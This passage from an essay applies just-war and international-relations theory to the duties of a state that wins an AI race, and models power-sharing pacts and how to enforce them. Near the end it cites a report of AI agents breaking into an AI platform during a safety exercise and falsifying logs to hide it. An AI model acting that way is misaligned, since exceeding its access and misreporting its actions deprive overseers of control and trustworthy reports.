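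If A disabled B's projects with a missile strike, there may have been a short war, with A as the aggressor. If A used a cyberattack, lawyers could dispute whether there was a war at all. On the subjection view, that question is less important, because B is at A's mercy either way. A also has duties because of the harm it did. In *Ending War* (2011), Rodin imagines a squatter who knocks over a candle in someone else's house. He has no right to be there, but he must stay and put out the fire, and he may have a stronger duty to do so than a lawful visitor who didn't start it. If the data centres A destroyed also ran B's water pumps and hospital records, A would have to restore those services before it did anything else.

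If A simply outgrew everyone, it has broken nothing and threatened nobody, so on the narrow reading it owes nothing as a victor. On Lazar's wider view, C's people have large claims to medicine and food if C is poor, but hardly any if C is a comfortable country with good hospitals. On the subjection view, A may not set C's taxes or choose its allies in either case.

It is also hard to say when A's duties would begin. A war usually ends with a ceasefire or a treaty, so everyone knows when the victor's duties start. There is no such date when one state outgrows the rest, and A might know months before anyone else that nobody could resist it. It would be better to look at each demand A makes. Suppose A asks C to close a large data centre. This year C could refuse and lose some trade. Three years later, C might lose its electricity if it refused. The same request would then be an order, and A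 would owe C what a victor owes: a reason connected to some real danger, a limit on what it asked for and a date for review.

So outgrowing others creates some duties of this kind, but they are mostly duties of restraint and do not require A to give up its lead. One objection is that this is too lenient, because the danger lies in one state's supremacy, however it came about. Rodin notes that classical balance-of-power theorists, such as Francis Bacon and Edmund Burke, thought states could go to war to prevent it. But that is a claim about what others may do to stop a state from becoming dominant, and it doesn't show what the dominant state owes them if it got there innocently.

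A might reply that its supremacy is good for everyone. Rodin considers two versions of this argument for American power. The first is that the world does better with some dominant state. He answers that this is no reason to prefer the present one, and that it might be wiser to speed up the handover to the likely successor. A would have no successor, so it would have to rely on the second version, that it is an especially benign state. Rodin suspects "delusional hubris" in any state that thinks it has a moral mandate to dominate the world. He would find the claim more plausible if outsiders, such as countries in neither camp, sincerely made it. But C's praise would no longer be good evidence once C was afraid to criticise A.

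### Winners in the wrong

Suppose A had no good reason to strike B's data centres. Lazar's rules for ending wars apply to just and unjust victors alike, and both must give up whatever they captured. He leaves the rights and wrongs of the war out of these rules partly because the two sides will never agree on who was right. He also sees little point in telling an unjust victor to punish its own leaders, which is like telling a thief to apologise. But a government can come to doubt its own case, or lose an election to people who always doubted it, and he accepts that the rules could guide a victor that had changed its mind.

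An unjust winner should have stricter duties of repair. Bellamy would hold it to the minimalist restraints and to any maximalist responsibilities on which there is a clear consensus. Rodin's squatter has had his post sent to the house and is expecting an important letter, but he may not stay to wait for it, because it is his own fault that he will lose something by leaving. A just A could keep limits on B's military AI for some years for the sake of its own security. An unjust A, like the squatter, could not defend those limits by pointing to what it would lose if B caught up. It would need a reason that did not depend on its own advantage, such as a danger to C.

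An unjust winner should also have less authority. Rodin and Evans both think a state may have to stay for a time after a war it was wrong to start, and Rodin counts the American occupation of Iraq as an example. Lazar doubts that anyone could regard institutions set up by an unjust victor as legitimate, so he thinks the victor might have to pay for reconstruction but should not run it. These views are compatible if A's engineers keep B's water running only for the first few weeks, when nobody else can. If A were just, it could reasonably ask for a larger role, but it would need the same outside review.

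A rule that places heavier duties on unjust winners would be very hard to enforce. Bellamy cites the political scientist David Welch's finding that modern states seldom doubt the justice of their cause. A would almost certainly call its strike defensive, and nobody could make it accept another verdict. The duties that don't depend on who was right are therefore the most useful. People in A who disagreed about the strike could still agree that their government should not plunder B or run its courts, and that it should help people in B who had lost their homes.

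## Whether a winner's promises can bind it

Every view of what a winner owes, except the view that it may simply dominate, depends on A holding back when nobody could force it to. A could promise to hold back, but Thomas Hobbes doubted that a ruler could bind itself even by its own laws. He wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "he that is bound to himself only is not bound," since a ruler could repeal its laws whenever it liked.

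A promise to B is different, because only B can release A from it. If A freely promised B a share of its medicines and then kept them all, A would wrong B, however weak B was. But B needs to know whether A is likely to keep its word, because B might have to give up something in return, such as its own AI programme. The best evidence is what strong states did after earlier wars.

### Why strong states have restrained themselves

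In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry asks what a state does when a major war leaves it far stronger than all others. It can dominate them, withdraw and leave them to their disputes, or build an order they will accept. He thinks a far-sighted state will often build such an order. Its power will probably decline as the others recover, but the institutions it sets up now may continue to serve its interests. It will also spend less on forcing other states to comply.

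The weaker states fear both that the leader will dominate them and that it will abandon them. So the leader offers to stay involved and limit its use of power, and in return they accept rules that mostly suit the leader. Ikenberry calls this strategic restraint. Alliances, regular meetings and voting rules make the offer believable, because they are slow to build and hard to replace once governments have organised their plans around them.

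Ikenberry compares the most developed version to a constitution. In a country with a working constitution, winning an election gives a party only limited power, so the losers can safely accept the result. He thinks institutions can do something similar, though weaker, between states. He expects such bargains when the leader is very far ahead, because it then has more to offer and more to preserve. He also expects them when the states are democracies, since foreigners can follow a democracy's debates, lobby its legislature and count on its policies to change slowly.

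### The settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945

Britain was the leading power after Napoleon's defeat in 1815. It gave Java back to the Dutch, though it kept the Cape of Good Hope, and its foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, worked to hold the wartime alliance together. The four main victors agreed to meet regularly. In 1818 they ended their occupation of France early and let France join them. But the arrangement depended on a handful of ministers and monarchs. Russia and Austria wanted to use it to put down revolutions. Britain objected, and after 1822 it stopped taking part in the congresses. Ikenberry thinks these governments could not bind themselves very far, partly because most of them were autocracies whose policy could change with the ruler's mind.

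In 1919 the United States had the world's largest economy, and its allies owed it a great deal of money. Woodrow Wilson proposed a League of Nations whose members would protect each other's territory. France wanted a firmer guarantee. It gave up its demand to separate the Rhineland from Germany, partly because Wilson and the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, promised to defend France against a German attack. But Wilson could not commit the United States without the Senate's consent, and the Senate rejected the peace treaty twice and never voted on the promise to France. Britain had made its own promise conditional on the American one, so France lost both.

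The United States was even stronger in 1945, with perhaps half of the world's manufacturing and a nuclear monopoly. It helped found the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. In 1949 it joined NATO, an alliance that Western European governments had pressed for and whose members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. But the treaty lets each member respond with "such action as it deems necessary", which left the United States wide discretion over how to respond. Ikenberry thinks the order lasted because its institutions made American power acceptable, and he points out that it outlived the Soviet threat.

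Two later episodes give mixed evidence of how far the United States had bound itself. In 1966 Charles de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military command and told foreign troops to leave. The Americans were annoyed but had left by the following year, so France passed Walzer's test of being able to order its protectors out. In August 1971 Richard Nixon stopped exchanging other governments' dollars for gold at a fixed price, although the postwar monetary system depended on that exchange. He did not consult his allies first, and they could do little except negotiate new exchange rates. Critics of Ikenberry, such as the political scientist Randall Schweller, think the institutions never restrained the United States much and that fear of the Soviet Union held its allies together.

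### When the weaker states have no leverage

Most of Ikenberry's reasons for restraint would not apply to A. A state that expects to decline has a motive to lock in good rules now, but A's lead might keep growing. Forcing other states to comply took many resources in 1945, but might take A few. The United States also needed help against the Soviet Union from the Europeans, including West Germany, and from Japan, while A would need very little from B and C.

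Ikenberry's claim that a bigger lead makes restraint more likely therefore cannot hold for leads of every size. It seems right for a state that is far ahead but still wants something from the others. Once the others have nothing left to trade, a bigger lead probably makes restraint less likely. The institutions would also be easier to abandon. Governments kept NATO partly because replacing its staff, plans and habits would have been a huge job, whereas A's AI might design and run a substitute within weeks.

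A would still have some motives to keep its promises. Many of its citizens might want other countries to accept their power willingly, or think that a decent country keeps its word. A's leaders might also be unsure that they had won, since they could not have rehearsed a war against B. And they could worry about who would govern A next. A party that expects to lose an election has a reason to want rules that limit whoever controls the AI, including rules on the treatment of foreigners. This applies Ikenberry's constitutional argument to A's domestic politics, and it only works if A still holds elections that the government can lose.

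These motives are too weak for B and C to rely on. Both have more to bargain with before anyone has won, when A still needs things from them and may still lose.

### The case for a pact before anyone has won

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that early international agreements could lead countries to choose cooperation over "a shot at domination". They reason that a sure 20% of the world's power may be better than a 20% chance of all of it, because the first fifth would be enough to make a country safe and very rich, and the rest would add much less. They also expect AI to create so much wealth that leaders who saw it coming might care more about increasing the total than about getting a slightly larger share.

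Before the present race, Tomasik (2013) suggested in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that rivals with different values may each do better on average by compromising than by fighting for everything. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares such a deal to insuring a house against lightning, which the owner can do only before the lightning strikes. On this account, as long as neither the United States nor China knows who would win, both should prefer committing to share some future power to gambling on the outcome.

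Suppose, for illustration, that a state values a share of power at the square root of that share, so that each extra bit matters less than the last. Nobody has measured how governments value power. Having all the power is worth 1 and having none is worth 0. A guaranteed 20% share is worth about 0.45, while a 20% chance of having it all is worth 0.2.

Suppose that A has a 0.6 chance of winning and B has a 0.4 chance. The gamble is worth 0.6 to A, and a 36% share is worth the same, because the square root of 0.36 is 0.6. So A should accept any share above 36%, and B should accept any share above 16%. These minimums add up to only 52%, so there are many divisions that both would prefer to the gamble. A 60/40 split, for example, is worth 0.775 to A instead of 0.6, and 0.632 to B instead of 0.4.

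The gain depends on the assumption that extra power matters less to a state the more it already has. If each state valued power in direct proportion to its share, A would refuse anything below 60% and B anything below 40%. They could agree only on a 60/40 split, and neither would gain from it. Leaders who want to run the whole world and care little about anything less would see no point in a pact.

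Even those leaders could gain if the pact also made the race less dangerous. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If catastrophe leaves both states with nothing, racing is worth only 0.51 to A and 0.34 to B, even when they value power in direct proportion to how much they hold. They could divide the remaining 0.15 only if the pact stopped the race, because a promise to share the prize does not make the AI safer.

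A believable promise to share might help stop the race. In the same model, a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, and a pact that guarantees the loser 40% makes it smaller. The model is simplified, comes from a preprint, and uses payoffs that its creators chose, so it shows the direction of the incentive but not its strength.

Conflicting estimates of who would win could prevent a deal. If A thinks it has a 0.8 chance of winning and B thinks its own chance is 0.7, A will want at least 64% and B at least 49%, which is more than there is to divide. Rendall and colleagues warn that states will probably disagree about how AI affects the balance of power, so conflicting estimates like these are quite likely. States may also be too frightened to wait for a deal. One commenter on *freeing thucydides*, a speculative LessWrong post about how AI might end rivalry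 between great powers, objects that fear of losing could become intolerable as the stakes rise, and that the contest could end in war.

Power is also hard to divide. If one state had 60% of the world's weapons, it might use them to take the other 40%. A workable pact would probably divide income, computing power and vetoes over particular uses of AI instead. It would also have to cover things that have little value yet, such as resources in space. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a country that seized most of those resources could come to dominate the others without attacking anyone.

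C has no chance of winning, so it would gain from any share at all. That leaves it with almost no bargaining power, and A and B could agree to divide the world between them, including C. If C makes chips that both need, or could host inspectors whom both trust, it might be able to insist on a place in the pact. Otherwise its place would depend on the moral claims that Fabre, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend. A and B would find those claims easier to accept before either had won, because each would be giving up part of an uncertain prize.

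### Why the winner would want to break it

So far the illustration assumes that the winner keeps the pact. Let q be the chance that it does. If the winner breaks the pact, it takes everything, and the result is the same as if nobody had signed. At a 60% share, signing is worth 0.775q + 0.6(1 − q) to A, or 0.6 + 0.175q, a gain of 0.175q over not signing.

Signing might also require A to slow its research or show inspectors things it would rather hide. If this lowers A's payoff by 0.05, A should sign only if q is above about 0.29. B gains more from the pact, about 0.232q, so if signing lowers its payoff by the same amount, q has to be above only about 0.22.

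These figures become less favorable to a pact as A pulls ahead. The table assumes that each state's share equals its chance of winning and that A still loses 0.05 by signing.

| A's chance of winning | A's gain if the winner is sure to pay | Chance of payment that A needs before it signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.207 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.175 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 0.116 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.049 | Even certainty is not enough |

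With a 0.9 chance of winning, A would hold out for a bigger share. It might accept 95%, and B would still prefer the other 5%, which it values at 0.22, to a one-in-ten chance of everything. A late pact is therefore possible, but it gives B much less. Forethought argues more generally that the expected gain from sharing power shrinks over time, which gives both sides a reason to settle early.

With a single q for both states, part of A's gain comes from the chance that A itself will win and cheat. Suppose instead that A knows it would keep its word. If it wins, it gives up 0.225 by settling for 60%. If B wins, A gets 0.775 instead of nothing, but only if B keeps its word too. Signing then makes sense for A only if B's chance of doing so is above 0.44, or about 0.6 once A counts the cost of signing. An honest state therefore has to trust its rival more than a dishonest one does before signing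 makes sense.

The pact was attractive to A because it was worth 0.775, while the gamble was worth 0.6. Once A has won, it has everything, which is worth 1, so keeping the pact would leave it 0.225 worse off. A's values need not have changed, because the pact was a good deal only while the outcome was uncertain. B would gain even more by breaking the pact if it won, because it had agreed to take only 40%.

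The pact is harder to enforce than insurance. A homeowner pays the premium before anyone knows whose house will burn, and can sue the insurer if it refuses to pay. Under the pact, the winner has to keep its promise only after it knows it has won, and nobody can sue it. States usually keep inconvenient promises partly because they want other states to believe their future ones. If A won, it would no longer need other states to believe it. B can foresee this and may refuse to sign, in which case both lose a deal they wanted.

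### What could make the promise more reliable

Inspections would be most useful before anyone had won, when they could show B whether A was secretly building far larger systems than the pact allowed and B could still respond. After A's victory, they would mainly expose any cheating by A to the world. AI may make inspections easier. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could help monitor arms control agreements, and MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI diplomats that use both sides' secrets to reach a deal and then forget everything except the deal. An AI inspector could perhaps work the same way, reading all of A's training records and reporting only whether A had broken a limit. B would want to examine the inspector's code and the machines it ran on, because otherwise it would be trusting A again.

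The pact's exit clause would matter as much as its inspections. Many arms control treaties let a member leave after giving notice. In December 2001 the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and in June 2002 it was free to build the defences the treaty had banned. If a pact to share power had such a clause, A would give notice as soon as it won. But a pact with no exit at all could be disastrous, for example if B's government began a genocide and was still entitled to 40% of everything. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* recommends more thought about safeguards and ways to void such deals, and describes deals between major powers as the most promising kind but also the hardest to bring about. A reasonable compromise would be to let a panel that neither A nor B controlled suspend a government's share,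 and to hold that share for its people until they had a better government.

A could also back its promises by letting others hold something it values. When Britain promised in 1748 to return the fortress of Louisbourg to France, it sent two noblemen to Paris as hostages until it did. The modern equivalent would be hardware that A needs and does not fully control, like the foreign data centres and divided keys in Forethought's plan for a joint project. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries now, to stop any one party from gaining extreme power. If B were not a democracy, this would protect B less than it would protect A's allies.

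In the illustration, the hostage has to be worth at least as much as A owes. If A can keep 100% by cheating and loses less than 40% when the others shut down their sites, it still gains by cheating. The hostage would also lose its value once A could make its own chips. Shared custody would therefore work best if A handed over part of B's share each month and never owed more than the others could take from it. A secret copy of the models would undermine this arrangement, which is another reason for inspections to start early.

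Domestic law can make a ruler's promises more reliable, at least to some people. The economic historians Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that England's kings had found it hard to borrow because nobody could make them repay. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxes and could stop the Crown from defaulting. These limits on the king's power let him borrow more, and government debt grew from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years. But many of the lenders also had influence in Parliament. B's citizens would have no votes in A's legislature, so they would need allies there, such as companies that earned money from the pact or a party that had campaigned for it.

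The law can also fail to protect them. In American courts, a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty, so an ordinary majority could cancel the payments. A constitutional amendment would be much harder to undo. It would also settle early on whether A's legislature agreed, whereas France gave up its claims on the Rhineland without knowing whether the U.S. Senate would agree. Neither a treaty nor an amendment would help if the people who controlled A's AI could ignore A's courts.

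The most ambitious idea is for both states to help train the winning system to refuse any order that broke the agreement, such as one to cut off B's payments or invade C. Rendall and colleagues mention that artificial general intelligence might let states make binding commitments, but add that this would also create opportunities for coercive diplomacy. A could use the same method to make a threat it could not call off, such as automatically blacking out B if B ever trained a large model.

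This would solve Hobbes's problem only if A could not release itself by retraining the system, in which case A would not fully control it. Nobody yet knows how to check that a model will keep to such a rule for decades, or that neither side has hidden an exception in it. Current systems are not encouraging. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in July 2026 and falsified logs to try to hide it. If a system were strong enough to hold A to its word but misunderstood the pact, it could be worse for everyone than a dishonest A.

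A pact can be worth signing even if all of these safeguards are imperfect. In the illustration, a q of 0.29 is enough to make signing in A's interest. But a just settlement should aim much higher, since at 0.29 the loser would still have about a 70% chance of getting nothing.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China are the states most likely to need such a pact, and they have begun to talk about AI, though not about sharing power. China's commerce ministry said the two governments held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents.

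The channel could be a first step towards inspections. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries also expected to exchange best practices for testing models before release. In the same speech, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

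Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi spoke about guarding against AI's safety risks and keeping AI under human control. By early December neither government seemed to have announced a separate November session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

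The Shenzhen understanding would do little for the loser of the race even if both countries kept it, because a human in A could still approve the conquest of C. Neither government has shown any interest in promising the other a share. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. The day after the meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

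The talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Trump tells Xi that they will never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has about two years left in office, and a pact to share power would have to bind later presidents who had never met Xi.
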